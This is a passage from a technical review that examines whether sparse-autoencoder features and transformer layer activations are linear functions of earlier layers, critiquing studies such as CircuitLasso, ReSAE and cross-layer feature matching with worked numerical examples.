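The rise from 78% to 99.1% also doesn't establish that deeper MLP blocks are more linear, because the test may have been easier in layer 5. The norm of the MLP output is about 4 in layer 1 and 54 in layer 5, and Riggs and colleagues scale their training losses by the square of this norm. If they scaled the per-feature differences the same way, the threshold permits a raw difference about 180 times as large in layer 5 as in layer 1. That would be fair if every feature's activations grew in proportion to the norm, but if a few outliers account for most of the growth, the test was much easier for ordinary features in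 layer 5.

Riggs and colleagues report losses on training data but not on held-out text. Any overfitting would favour the more flexible hidden-layer map, causing the headline figure to understate how linear the features are.

There is also an untrained map that would help to interpret the scores, because the function from upstream to downstream features is known:

$$z^{\text{down}} = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}\,\text{MLP}(\hat h + \varepsilon) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr)$$

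Here $\hat h$ is the upstream SAE's reconstruction, $\varepsilon$ is its error, and $\text{MLP}$ includes the normalisation before the block. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives a prediction based only on the upstream features and the network's real nonlinearity. If this prediction is also poor, the upstream dictionary lacks something the block uses. If it is good but the linear map's prediction is poor, the computation is nonlinear. Riggs and colleagues write out the same chain of operations without the error term but do not use it as a baseline.

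### Two sparse formulas and a puzzle about attention

To get readable formulas, Riggs and colleagues keep only the features that pass, then refit the linear map with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. They try six penalty strengths between $10^{-7}$ and 100, find the best trade-off near $10^{-3}$, and use $8\times10^{-4}$. The "former", "old" and "young" formula comes from this fit. It gives "young" less than half the weight of either other word, and the downstream feature does fire about half as strongly on "young". In one text, removing the upstream "former" feature worsens the model's prediction of "Soviet" by 5.5 logits (a logit is the score a model gives a token before it computes probabilities). This ablation doesn't show that the effect passes through the downstream feature in the formula.

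The second formula has a negative weight:

$$z_{\text{later}} = 0.68\,z_{\text{said}} - 0.21\,z_{\text{said after a quotation}}$$

The first upstream feature fires on words such as "said" in many contexts. The second fires on these words shortly after a quotation, and in one example, removing the quotation mark reduces its activation from 5.1 to 0. The downstream feature fires on "said" when no quotation comes before it, so Riggs and colleagues read the formula as "A and not B".

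The weights alone don't guarantee this. To cancel the first feature exactly, the second has to fire 0.68/0.21, or about 3.2, times as strongly. At an activation of 5.1, the second feature subtracts 1.07, which cancels the first only up to an activation of 1.6. If the first feature were also at 5.1, the formula would predict 2.4 after a quotation, where the downstream feature should be inactive. Riggs and colleagues mention that the first feature's strong activations almost all occur without a preceding quotation. The first feature may therefore already separate most of the cases, and the subtraction may only correct a small remainder.

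The features that fail the test proved much harder to interpret. In layer 4, the feature with the largest difference has 112 positive weights above 0.1 from the trained map's hidden units, while the median feature has nine. Of 30 hidden units inspected in layer 3, only one had a single clear meaning, compared with about 80% in layer 1. Training the hidden layer to be sparse, with about 25 units active at a time, did not make the units noticeably more readable.

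Riggs and colleagues repeated the comparison on attention blocks, predicting each attention output only from features at the same position. Many features again looked linear. This is strange because attention is meant to bring in information from other positions, and the predictors include no features from those positions. They call the result weird and caution that they did not normalise these losses as they did for the MLP.

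A regression can produce this result even when the information comes from elsewhere. Suppose an attention head at the word "York" copies information from the preceding word "New" into the current position. A "York" feature at the current position will predict the head's output well because "York" often follows "New", even though the information came from "New" and not from that feature. Riggs and colleagues describe all their results as correlational and name gradients or interventions as the next step.

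Each of their fits also spans a single block. They propose combining the earlier residual features with the MLP and attention features to obtain the next layer's residual stream, but they did not test the combined formula. Errors accumulate when fits are chained across layers. If each feature has one parent and the errors are unrelated, the $R^2$ values multiply, so five chained fits with an $R^2$ of 0.9 each give an end-to-end $R^2$ of 0.59.

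### What a Lasso fit detects

Least squares with a penalty on absolute weights is called the Lasso. With one upstream feature, whose activations over all tokens form the vector $x$, it chooses the weight $w$ that minimises

$$\lVert y - wx\rVert^2 + \lambda|w|$$

If ordinary least squares gives a positive weight $w_0$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \max\left(w_0 - \frac{\lambda}{2\lVert x\rVert^2},\; 0\right)$$

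The Lasso's penalty shrinks every weight and sets small ones to zero, so it produces short formulas. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, generally leaves all weights nonzero.

The Lasso penalty reduces an upstream feature's weight more when the feature fires rarely. In a million tokens, a feature that fires at strength 1 on 10,000 of them has $\lVert x\rVert^2 = 10{,}000$, and one that fires on 100 has $\lVert x\rVert^2 = 100$. With $\lambda = 100$, the penalty lowers the first feature's weight by 0.005 and the second's by 0.5, so a weight of 0.4 falls to 0.395 for the common feature and to zero for the rare one. Scaling each predictor to unit length before fitting changes the reduction to $\lambda/(2\lVert x\rVert)$, so the rare feature's weight is reduced by ten times as much as the common one's instead of a hundred times. A missing edge in a Lasso fit is therefore weak evidence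 that the downstream feature doesn't depend on a rare upstream one.

The penalty also resolves part of the ambiguity between correlated features. If two upstream features always have the same activation, weights of 3 and −2 give the same prediction as 1 and 0, but the Lasso selects against them because their absolute values add up to 5 instead of 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1, so the penalty does not distinguish them from 1 and 0. In real data two features are never quite identical, and the Lasso often keeps one and drops the other because of a small difference in fit. A three-term formula may therefore be one of several that fit about equally well.

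### CircuitLasso on circuits with known answers

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method that uses this regression to reduce computation. Two layers with 32,768 features each have about 1.07 billion possible connections, far too many to test with separate interventions. CircuitLasso runs one forward pass per text to record activations, then fits the regression to them.

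Let $X$ hold the activations, with one row per component and one column per observation. The method solves

$$\min_A\; \lVert X - A^{\top}X\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight from component $i$ to component $j$. Without a further condition and with a small penalty, the solution would be close to the identity matrix, since every component predicts itself perfectly. CircuitLasso therefore sets $A_{ij}$ to zero unless the network computes $i$ before $j$. This rules out cycles, and the problem splits into ordinary Lasso regressions. For SAE features, Yin and colleagues fit each pair of consecutive layers separately.

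The first test of the method uses InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose true circuits are known. The components here are attention and MLP outputs rather than SAE features. The baselines are edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the output, and a more accurate variant, EAP-ig. The error is the number of missed connections plus spurious ones, averaged over 16 synthetic cases and one circuit from a language task.

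| Method | Mean error | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 s |

Yin and colleagues claim comparable accuracy with less computation, and the table supports this, but the absolute accuracy is modest. The true circuits in the synthetic cases have 3.3 connections on average, so a method that returned no connections would have an error of 3.3. On the same cases, the linear version has an error of about 2.4 and EAP-ig about 2.2. The linear version recovers 40% of the true connections on average, and none in four of the 16 cases. Missed connections make up 81% of its errors, as one would expect from a penalty that removes weak weights.

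The nonlinear version fits each component with a kernel or a small neural network. It finds slightly more of the true connections, but Yin and colleagues consider the gain too small to justify the extra time. The small gain doesn't show that the components are linear functions of one another, because the regression only needs a weight clearly different from zero to detect a connection, and a nonlinear dependence usually produces one. For example, a logical AND of two inputs that are each active half the time gets a weight of 0.5 on both, so the Lasso can identify both inputs even though no linear formula reproduces the AND.

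### CircuitLasso on GPT-2 Small

Yin and colleagues apply their method to SAE features from GPT-2 Small, using a dictionary of 32,768 features at the output of each of its 12 layers. The texts are 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled as grammatical or not. They fit the features of consecutive layers to each other and those of the last layer to the label, then trace important features backwards through their strongest parents.

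They observe that a feature for words ending in "-self" has a counterpart in every layer from 8 to 12, which they call persistence. They also observe that one feature in layer 9 merges the concepts of two features from layer 8, and that a "-self" feature in layer 10 leads to one in layer 11 that responds only to "himself".

Persistence is the least surprising of these, because the residual stream carries information forward by default. A single linear connection can't produce the dropping pattern. A fixed weight on a general "-self" feature predicts the same activation for "itself" as for "himself" if the upstream feature fires equally on both. Something else has to suppress "itself", either another upstream feature with a negative weight or a threshold. In the next step, the "-self" feature in layer 12 fires at about 1.3 on "itself", although the parent shown for it in layer 11 responds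 only to "himself". If the parent's label is right, information about "itself" must arrive by a route that the traced path omits. Yin and colleagues chose the paths they show for readability, so we can't infer from these examples how common any of the patterns is.

They describe one connection as spurious, in which a "hunger" or "thirst" feature in layer 11 is a parent of the "-self" feature in layer 12. They attribute it to sentences in the data that contain both concepts, such as "He said that himself was hungry". They also average every feature over the tokens of a sentence before fitting, which makes such links more likely. In this sentence the "-self" feature fires at 1.35 on "himself" and is zero on the other seven tokens, so its average is 0.17. A hunger feature that fires only on "hungry" would also have a positive average, so the two features would appear to be active together even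 though they never fire on the same token.

Sentence length adds to the problem. The "-self" feature fires at about 1.53 in both "Kiss himself" and "This list includes my name on itself", but its average is 0.31 in the first and 0.17 in the second, only because the second is longer. Length scales the average of every other feature that fires once in these sentences by the same factor, so unrelated features become correlated. If $z^{\text{down}} = Wz^{\text{up}}$ holds on every token, it also holds for the averages. But it can hold for the averages without holding on every token, so a good fit to sentence averages isn't evidence for a token-level decomposition. One advantage of averaging is that the upstream averages include features at earlier positions that attention could have used.

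Another connection runs from a layer 8 feature for eating food to the layer 9 hunger feature. Yin and colleagues call it anti-causal because people usually feel hungry before they eat. But that is the order of events in the world, and a network could well use words about food as evidence that a text is about hunger, so the connection's direction is not in itself a mistake.

Most importantly for the question of linear decomposition, the study reports no $R^2$ for any feature. Its circuits list a feature's strongest parents but not how much of the feature's variance they explain. If the penalty were weak, the fit on the training sentences would be uninformative anyway, because with 32,768 predictors and 8,551 observations, ordinary least squares can usually match every target exactly, even random noise.

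The regression from the last layer's features to the grammaticality label overfits without a penalty, reaching 99.4% accuracy on the training sentences but 71.1% on the test sentences. The best penalty raises test accuracy to 72.8%. A penalty strong enough to shrink the weights almost to nothing still gives 69.1%, so the features add less than four percentage points to the accuracy of a regression that barely uses them. This result doesn't directly measure the fits between layers, which may be much better, but Yin and colleagues give no comparable held-out figures for those.

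The CircuitLasso paper does test whether the selected features matter to the model. Faithfulness measures how much of the output remains when only the circuit's features are kept (ideally 1), and completeness measures how much remains without them (ideally 0). In feature ablations inside GPT-2, CircuitLasso's circuits score about as well as those of SHIFT, a method that selects features by intervention. The paper also ablates individual connections and finds that a small subset determines the prediction. This second test sets weights to zero in the fitted linear model, not in GPT-2, so it shows which connections the regression depends on but can't confirm that GPT-2 uses them.

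### From association to effect

Yin and colleagues warn against treating their weights as exact causal effects and use them only to rank connections. They describe the regression's residual as linearisation error rather than random noise, because a network's activations are deterministic. They also acknowledge that the regression leaves out influences carried by the residual stream and the SAE's reconstruction error.

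More data of the same kind would not remove this limitation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about the effect of SAE features on a model's output, where a stronger observational score need not mean a larger effect under intervention. Observational data do not determine the average effect unless some further assumption restricts how the output can respond.

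The "former" and "old" features show how this happens between layers. They never fire on the same token, so adding $5ab$ to the regression formula, where $a$ and $b$ are their activations, changes none of its predictions on real text. The extra term matters only if someone switches on the "old" feature at the word "former". A researcher who uses the regression to predict the effect of that intervention is assuming linearity.

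A concentrated weight matrix does not guarantee a good fit either. As a control, Kaneko and colleagues train a linear map directly from one layer's sparse features to the next layer's, and allow the first dictionary to adapt to the task. The resulting weights look very readable, with each upstream feature sending on average 77% of its total absolute weight to only five downstream features. But the first layer's pre-activations predict the next layer's with a pooled $R^2$ of 0.309, slightly below the 0.323 from carrying the activation forward unchanged. The researchers conclude that concentrated weights are easy to obtain and insufficient on their own.

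Their scoring procedure is the most careful of the three studies. They fit the ridge regression on 100,000 tokens, choose the penalty on another 10,000 and compute $R^2$ on a further 10,000, with no averaging over sentences. The procedure does not include a separate score for each feature or a nonlinear comparison like the one in the Pythia test.

Combining the two designs would separate the cases that matter. For each downstream feature, a researcher could compute the held-out $R^2$ from its best single parent, from a few parents, and from a nonlinear map of all upstream features. Some hypothetical results show how to read the scores:

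| One parent | A few parents | Nonlinear map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | A copy of one upstream feature |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.92 | A linear combination |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | A nonlinear function, or a sum with very many terms |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | Information missing from the upstream features |

A full linear fit would separate the two explanations in the third row.

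## How much of a whole layer's activation an affine map predicts

A coarser test does without sparse features. The analyst records the whole activation at two layers on many tokens and finds the matrix $A$ and vector $c$ that minimise the squared error in

$$h^{\text{later}} \approx A\,h^{\text{earlier}} + c$$

The score is again $R^2$, usually pooled over all coordinates. To see how this bears on features, suppose the map were exact. Putting the upstream SAE's split of $h^{\text{earlier}}$ into a downstream feature's pre-activation would give

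$$a_j = \sum_i (e_j\cdot A d_i)\,z_i + e_j\cdot A\varepsilon + \text{constant}$$

Every downstream pre-activation would then be a fixed weighted sum of upstream features, apart from the upstream reconstruction error. If $A$ is the identity matrix, these weights are the virtual weights.

### How copying raises the score

Write $h^{\text{later}} = h^{\text{earlier}} + u$, where the update $u$ is everything that the blocks in between add. An affine map can reproduce the first term perfectly. Its errors on $h^{\text{later}}$ are therefore exactly the errors of the best affine map from $h^{\text{earlier}}$ to $u$, and only the variance in the denominator changes:

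$$1 - R^2_{\text{stream}} = \bigl(1 - R^2_{\text{update}}\bigr)\,\frac{\text{Var}(u)}{\text{Var}(h^{\text{later}})}$$

Suppose the update is noise, unrelated to the earlier activation and one fifth as long. If the earlier activation has variance 1, the update has variance 0.04 and the later activation has variance 1.04. The map then scores $1/1.04$, or 0.96, although it predicts nothing about the update. If it predicted half of the update's variance, the score would rise only to 0.98.

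Small updates are common in practice. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measures the angle between the activations of neighbouring layers and finds that most middle layers turn the activation vector by similarly small angles, while the first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees. The noise in the example turns the vector by about 11 degrees. We should therefore expect an affine map to score high in the middle of a network, whatever the blocks there compute.

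### Near-perfect scores and what followed

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted linear maps between every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. Their baseline used the earlier activation, unchanged, as the prediction of the later one. The fitted maps had a higher $R^2$ throughout, and in BERT the baseline failed to approximate the later activation between most layers. Some of this gap may be uninteresting, because merely rescaling the vectors in later layers lowers the baseline's $R^2$, while a fitted matrix can correct for the rescaling.

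They also replaced individual components with linear maps, and replacing attention worsened the model's predictions least. This is puzzling because a map that sees only one position cannot move information between positions, as attention does. The Pythia-70M regressions raised the same puzzle, since features at the current position predicted attention outputs surprisingly well.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They centre the activations of two adjacent layers, scale each set to a total size of 1 to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and compute

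$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y\rVert^2$$

*Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear* measures how well an affine map predicts a layer's activation from an earlier layer's, using the pooled $R^2$ on the tokens used for the fit. It reports scores close to 1 for all the decoder models tested, with a headline value of 0.99. The score falls significantly when the earlier activation is subtracted and only the update is scored. The paper gives the small size of the updates as a partial explanation.

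A stream score of 0.99 isn't enough to tell how well the map predicts the update unless we also know the update's size. If the update accounts for 4% of the later activation's variance, a score of 0.99 means the map predicts 75% of the update. If it accounts for 1%, the map predicts none of it. In a training experiment in the same paper, a penalty pulled the activations of adjacent layers closer together but made the updates less linear.

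The follow-up paper *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) computes the map's error separately for each token. The error tends to be smallest at tokens from which a trained decoder can best reconstruct the preceding text, which are often punctuation and articles. The correlation between low error and good reconstruction ranges from 0.05 to 0.56 across 13 models. Because the error is for the full activation, a token whose vector barely changes between layers counts as linear. The correlation may therefore partly reflect smaller updates at the tokens that allow good reconstruction.

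*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) deletes a run of consecutive blocks and fits a linear map to compensate. With a quarter of Llama 2 7B removed and no retraining, the model kept 92.5% of its average score on ten benchmarks, but at higher compression it needs retraining. Accuracy barely changed on MMLU, a set of exam questions (46.8% to 46.4%), but fell from 41.6% to 25.2% on CHID, a test of Chinese idioms. The method picks the run of blocks that changes the activation's direction least and leaves the residual stream's copy of the activation in place, so the fitted map has little to compensate for.

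### The MLP output alone

Subtracting the part of the activation that the residual stream copies forward gives a fairer test. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fits an affine map from each MLP block's input to its output, excluding the residual stream, in three models with 12 blocks each. On held-out text, the $R^2$ ranges from about 0.2 to 0.996. It doesn't change smoothly with depth: in GPT-2 it is 0.996 at block 2, counting from 0, and 0.22 at block 8. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function but very different profiles, so the degree of linearity depends on training. Each model's profile is nearly the same on encyclopaedia text, a novel and mathematical puzzles.

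In Pythia-160m, the score mostly rises over the later blocks, from 0.71 at block 6 to 0.99 at block 11. This gives some support to the rise with depth in the Pythia-70M feature regressions, which was in doubt because of how the errors there were scaled. In GPT-2, the score also rises at the end, from 0.22 at block 8 to 0.71 at block 11, but it stays below the first three blocks' scores, so a transformer's deeper blocks aren't always more linear than its earlier ones.

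A high score can also come from very few directions:

| MLP block | R² | Median R² of one coordinate | Effective rank | Perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 | 52 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 | 76 |

The effective rank is the smallest rank at which a map reaches 90% of the full $R^2$. The last column gives the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the model's average prediction loss) when the affine map replaces the block. In GPT-2's block 1, a single output direction with very large variance accounts for nearly all of the $R^2$, and the map predicts the typical coordinate poorly. In llama-160m's block 0, the map misses only 4% of the variance, yet perplexity rises by 76 from a base of about 41, so the small unexplained part can matter a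 lot to the rest of the network.

Whipp also shows that a study can easily underestimate linearity if its regression hasn't converged. After 3,000 steps of gradient descent, a linear map for GPT-2's block 1 had an $R^2$ of about 0.25, while the exact least-squares solution reached 0.95. Any regression trained iteratively needs to be checked for this error.

To find out what the affine map misses, Whipp adds a layer that can compute 16 products of linear read-outs. This raises $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in the median block and by at most 0.13. The result rules out only nonlinearity dominated by a few such products. A block could still compute thousands of different logical ANDs of two features, since each AND would need a product and 16 are too few for that.

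Attention also contributes to a layer's update. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) finds that a restricted function of the current token's vector captures a large fraction of the whole update. The rest has a different geometry and isn't just a small correction in the same direction.

### Training an SAE on what the map leaves over

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use affine maps to decide what a later SAE should learn. Their concern is that SAEs trained separately at each layer spend capacity on relearning information that the residual stream carries forward. They select a few layers, fit an affine map from each one to the next on 500,000 tokens, and compute the remainder

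$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

where $m$ numbers the selected layers. The first selected layer gets an SAE on its activation, and every later one gets an SAE trained only on its remainder. The reconstructions then form a chain:

$$\hat h_{m+1} = A_m \hat h_m + c_m + \hat r_{m+1}$$

In these residualized SAEs (ReSAEs), every pre-activation after the first selected layer is a linear read-out of the remainder from a least-squares fit on the previous selected layer's activation. On the data used for the fit, that remainder is uncorrelated with the previous activation, so no affine function of the previous activation can predict the pre-activations, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty. The matrices $A_m$ hold all of the linear dependence between selected layers, whether it comes from copying or from combining. The ReSAE features describe only the rest, which includes nonlinear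 computation and information that attention brings from other tokens.

Poduval and colleagues test affine maps between selected layers of two models. In Pythia-1.4B they use layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, and in Gemma-2-9B they use layers spaced 4, 6 or 8 apart. The maps explain a large fraction of the later activation's variance in both models. In Gemma, the mean $R^2$ falls as the distance between layers grows. Some decline would occur even if every block were equally linear, because more blocks have added to the residual stream and the part copied from the earlier layer is a smaller share of the total.

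In Pythia, ordinary SAEs explain 0.823 to 0.902 of the activation's variance, depending on the number $k$ of features active per token (40 to 320). ReSAEs explain 0.780 to 0.864. The lower values are unsurprising, since the map has already removed the easily predictable part and the SAE has to learn the rest.

ReSAE dictionaries are less redundant than those of ordinary SAEs. Poduval and colleagues measure redundancy by averaging each decoder direction's highest cosine similarity with another direction. At $k = 80$, the average is 0.189 for ReSAEs and 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. Random directions would give about 0.10 in dictionaries of this size (65,536 features in 2,048 dimensions), so residualization removes roughly a quarter of the similarity above chance. Both averages are low enough that most directions in either kind of dictionary have no near duplicate among those compared.

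The main claim is that ReSAEs give a lower cross entropy (the model's average prediction loss) than ordinary SAEs when reconstructions replace the model's activations at all four layers. This holds at every $k$ if each SAE receives the activation from an unmodified run. With ReSAEs at $k = 320$, cross entropy is 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model, so perplexity is 15% higher. Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs preserve the parts of the activation that matter most to later computation, even though they reconstruct less of its variance than ordinary SAEs do.

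The number of active features may confound this comparison. A ReSAE reconstruction at layer 18 uses the active features of all four dictionaries in the chain, up to 1,280 at $k = 320$, while an ordinary SAE uses 320. If each replacement overwrites the activation at every position, the model's output in this test depends only on the reconstruction at layer 18, where ReSAEs have the largest advantage in active features. A comparison with equal total numbers of active features would show how much of the gain comes from residualization.

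Replacing activations during a single run is harder, because each later SAE receives an activation that the earlier replacements have changed. Here ordinary SAEs do better at $k = 40$ and 80, and ReSAEs do better at 160 and 320. Poduval and colleagues suggest that ReSAEs do worse at small $k$ because a very small number of features can't represent the remainder, and the affine chain can't recover what the SAE fails to encode. In Gemma, where $k$ is 160, ReSAEs raise the cross entropy by 0.743 to 1.093 and ordinary SAEs raise it by 1.591 to 2.371. All of these increases at least double the perplexity.

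Results are mixed on tests of individual features. At $k = 40$, a linear classifier using five features reaches 87.9% accuracy with ReSAEs and 84.9% with ordinary SAEs. But ordinary SAEs score higher in all eight Pythia comparisons that test whether ablating features removes a spurious association from a classifier without harming its main task.

### Linear and nonlinear SAE error

A regression on SAE features omits the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) splits this error in two by fitting a linear map from a layer's activation to the error of that layer's SAE. The part the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. The linear error is linear in the activation at the same layer, but not necessarily in earlier layers' features.

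Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explains between 15% and 72% of the error vector's variance. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error stays about constant as dictionaries get wider at a fixed sparsity, so extra features mainly reduce the linear part. They infer that a larger SAE would find fewer new features in the nonlinear error than in the linear error. In support of this, an SAE trained on the nonlinear error leaves 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error.

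Engels and colleagues then try to predict the SAE error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from earlier SAEs. In this model, the layer's activation is the sum of the previous layer's activation, a normalised attention output and an MLP output. Linear maps from the SAE reconstructions of these earlier components explain 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. Layer 20's own SAE reconstruction explains 50% of the nonlinear error, but they caution that this figure may be misleading, because the nonlinear error is defined as the activation minus that reconstruction and the linear error.

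Earlier SAE outputs therefore recover little of what the later SAE misses. The cause may again be nonlinear computation or gaps in the earlier dictionaries. Either way, an analyst who traces features from layer to layer still has to include a large error term at each step.

### From a dense matrix to individual features

Pooled scores give little weight to rare features. Suppose a layer's activation has a total variance of 100, and its blocks add a new feature that writes a vector of length 3 on one token in 10,000. The feature contributes about $9 \times 0.0001 = 0.0009$ to the variance. An affine map with an $R^2$ of 0.99 leaves a variance of 1 unexplained, so it could completely miss about 1,100 such features in separate directions.

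Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, avoid this problem by scoring their maps one SAE feature at a time. They fit affine maps between layers of Gemma 2 2B, project the true and predicted activations onto a downstream feature's decoder direction, and compute $R^2$ over the tokens where the feature fires. For features at layer 10, many scores exceed 0.95 when the map starts one or four layers earlier. Scores generally fall as the distance between layers grows, and they are lower for features in later layers. At layer 21, however, the average score is lowest when the map starts ten layers earlier and rises at longer distances, and the paper does not explain why.

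These scores are probably higher than they would be across all features, because Szablewski and Masiak keep about 5% of the features at each layer, chosen for quality, and drop any with an $R^2$ below −1. They also score only the tokens where a feature fires, so the scores don't measure whether the map can predict when the feature fires.

They estimate the size of the subspace that carries information linearly as

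$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \rho_i^2\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

where the $\rho_i$ are the correlations between matched directions at the two layers. Into layer 10, it comes to 2,198 of the model's 2,304 dimensions from one layer earlier and 1,291 from ten layers earlier. But the formula measures how evenly the correlations are spread, regardless of their strength. If every correlation were 0.1, it would give the full 2,304 dimensions, although the map would explain only 1% of the variance in each direction.

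Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that their maps can't distinguish features carried forward from linear combinations of earlier ones, because $A$ is dense and the fit doesn't favour formulas with few features. Suppose the map perfectly predicts a downstream feature's pre-activation. The feature's weight on upstream feature $i$ is $(A^{\top}e_j)\cdot d_i$, where we assume $A^{\top}e_j$ has length 1. If $A^{\top}e_j$ lines up with one decoder direction, that upstream feature gets a weight near 1, and the downstream feature may be a copy of it. If it points in a random direction relative to the 16,384 upstream features, a typical weight is about 0.02 and the largest about 0.08, so no short formula stands out. The $R^2$ is 1 in both cases, so a high score shows that a linear read-out could obtain the downstream feature from the earlier activation, but not whether a few upstream features are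 enough. Testing that requires the individual weights or a sparse regression on the features themselves.

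## Which features are copied, combined or dropped between layers

Feature matching compares individual features instead of whole activations. For each feature in one layer's dictionary, researchers look for a counterpart in another layer's. They have treated two features as the same if they fire on the same tokens, if a dictionary shared by all layers uses one entry for both, or if they write in the same direction. None of these methods fits a weighted sum of features, so they detect copies better than combinations.

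### Features that fire together

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compares every feature in GPT-2 Small with every feature in the next layer. The SAEs have 24,576 features at each of 12 points in the residual stream, which makes more than 6 billion pairs. The paper computes four measures of similarity on 10 million tokens of text. Three of them use only whether a feature is active, meaning at least 20% of its maximum activation.

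Suppose an upstream feature is active on $n_u = 1{,}000$ tokens, a downstream feature on $n_d = 400$, and both on $n_{ud} = 380$.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $n_{ud}/n_u$: how often the downstream feature fires when the upstream one does | 0.38 |
| Necessity | $n_{ud}/n_d$: how often the upstream feature fires when the downstream one does | 0.95 |
| Jaccard | $n_{ud}/(n_u+n_d-n_{ud})$: the overlap as a share of all tokens where either fires | 0.37 |
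| Pearson | Covariance of the two activations, divided by the product of their standard deviations | 0.60 if activations are 0 or 1 |

High necessity with low sufficiency, as in this example, suggests that the downstream feature is a narrower version of the upstream one. Balcells and colleagues find several such cases. In one, a layer 2 feature fires on the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related layer 4 feature fires mainly on evidence in court. A fixed weight on the general feature alone can't produce this narrowing, as with the "-self" features in Yin and colleagues' Lasso circuits.

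Matching features by Pearson correlation is related to regression, because the squared correlation is the $R^2$ of the best affine prediction of a feature from a single parent in the earlier layer. Balcells and colleagues call a feature "passed through" if some feature in the next layer has a correlation of at least 0.95 with it, which means the parent explains at least 90% of the later feature's variance. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, rising to about 80% in the later layers.

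Some features persist across many layers. A feature for the word "panic" has a close match in each successive layer from 0 to 6, with correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96. The feature can still drift over these six steps. If the deviations at each step are unrelated, the correlation between the layer 0 and layer 6 features is the product of the six values, 0.89, which would fail the 0.95 test. Without that assumption, it could be as low as about 0.40.

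### How far the pass-through rate depends on the threshold

Balcells and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.95 by looking at pairs of features near a candidate value, judging from their descriptions whether they meant the same thing, and moving the threshold up or down accordingly. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, and some are wrong. It described one feature as concerning padding or cushioning, although the feature fires on the words "pad" and "pads". It described the matching feature in the next layer, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the first, as concerning objects with flat surfaces. Such errors make true copies look different, which would push the threshold up and the pass-through rate down.

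The threshold is strict even without such errors. Suppose a downstream feature fires only on tokens where an upstream one fires, but misses one in ten of them. If activations are 0 or 1 and the features are rare, the correlation is $\sqrt{0.9}$, or 0.949, so the feature counts as having disappeared. At a threshold of 0.9, it could miss 19% of the tokens and still count as a copy. A slightly different bias in the SAE can easily cause that many misses.

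A feature can also "appear" at a layer although it is fully linear in earlier features. Take the formula for "former", "old" and "young" from Pythia-70M, with weights of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.10, and suppose that it is exact and that the three upstream features fire equally often and equally strongly. The correlation of the later feature with "former", its best single parent, is then

$$\frac{0.26}{\sqrt{0.26^2+0.23^2+0.10^2}} = 0.72$$

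One parent feature explains 52% of this feature's variance, and three together explain all of it. A pass-through test would still classify the feature as new. The share of features classified as new is therefore an upper limit on the share that the intervening blocks compute nonlinearly, and the true share may be much lower.

The match rate between layers also needs a baseline, because two SAEs trained on the same layer don't learn identical dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 93–94% of the activation's variance in Pythia-1.4B at block 12. When that direction bypasses the SAE, the overlap between the top 50 features of separately trained dictionaries rises from 8% to 92%. If dictionaries for one layer can overlap by only 8%, a low match rate between two layers is weak evidence that the network changed anything.

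### Why two necessary parents do not prove an AND

Balcells and colleagues also search for logic gates. They treat a downstream feature as an approximate AND if it has exactly two upstream neighbours whose necessity is at least 0.999. For example, a layer 2 feature for mentions of Estonia has two such parents in layer 1. One fires on places in the Baltic region, and the other fires on place names, especially Estonia, and on people in legal matters.

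An AND of two parent features fires only when both are active, and whenever both are active. High necessity for each parent establishes only the first condition. If each parent is active on 99.9% of the tokens where the downstream feature fires, both are active on at least 99.8% of them. But suppose the two parents are active together on 1,000 tokens, and the downstream feature fires on 300 of these and nowhere else. Both necessities are 1, yet the feature is inactive on 70% of the tokens where an AND would fire. The missing measure is joint sufficiency, the fraction of tokens with both parents active on which the downstream feature also fires, here 300/1,000.

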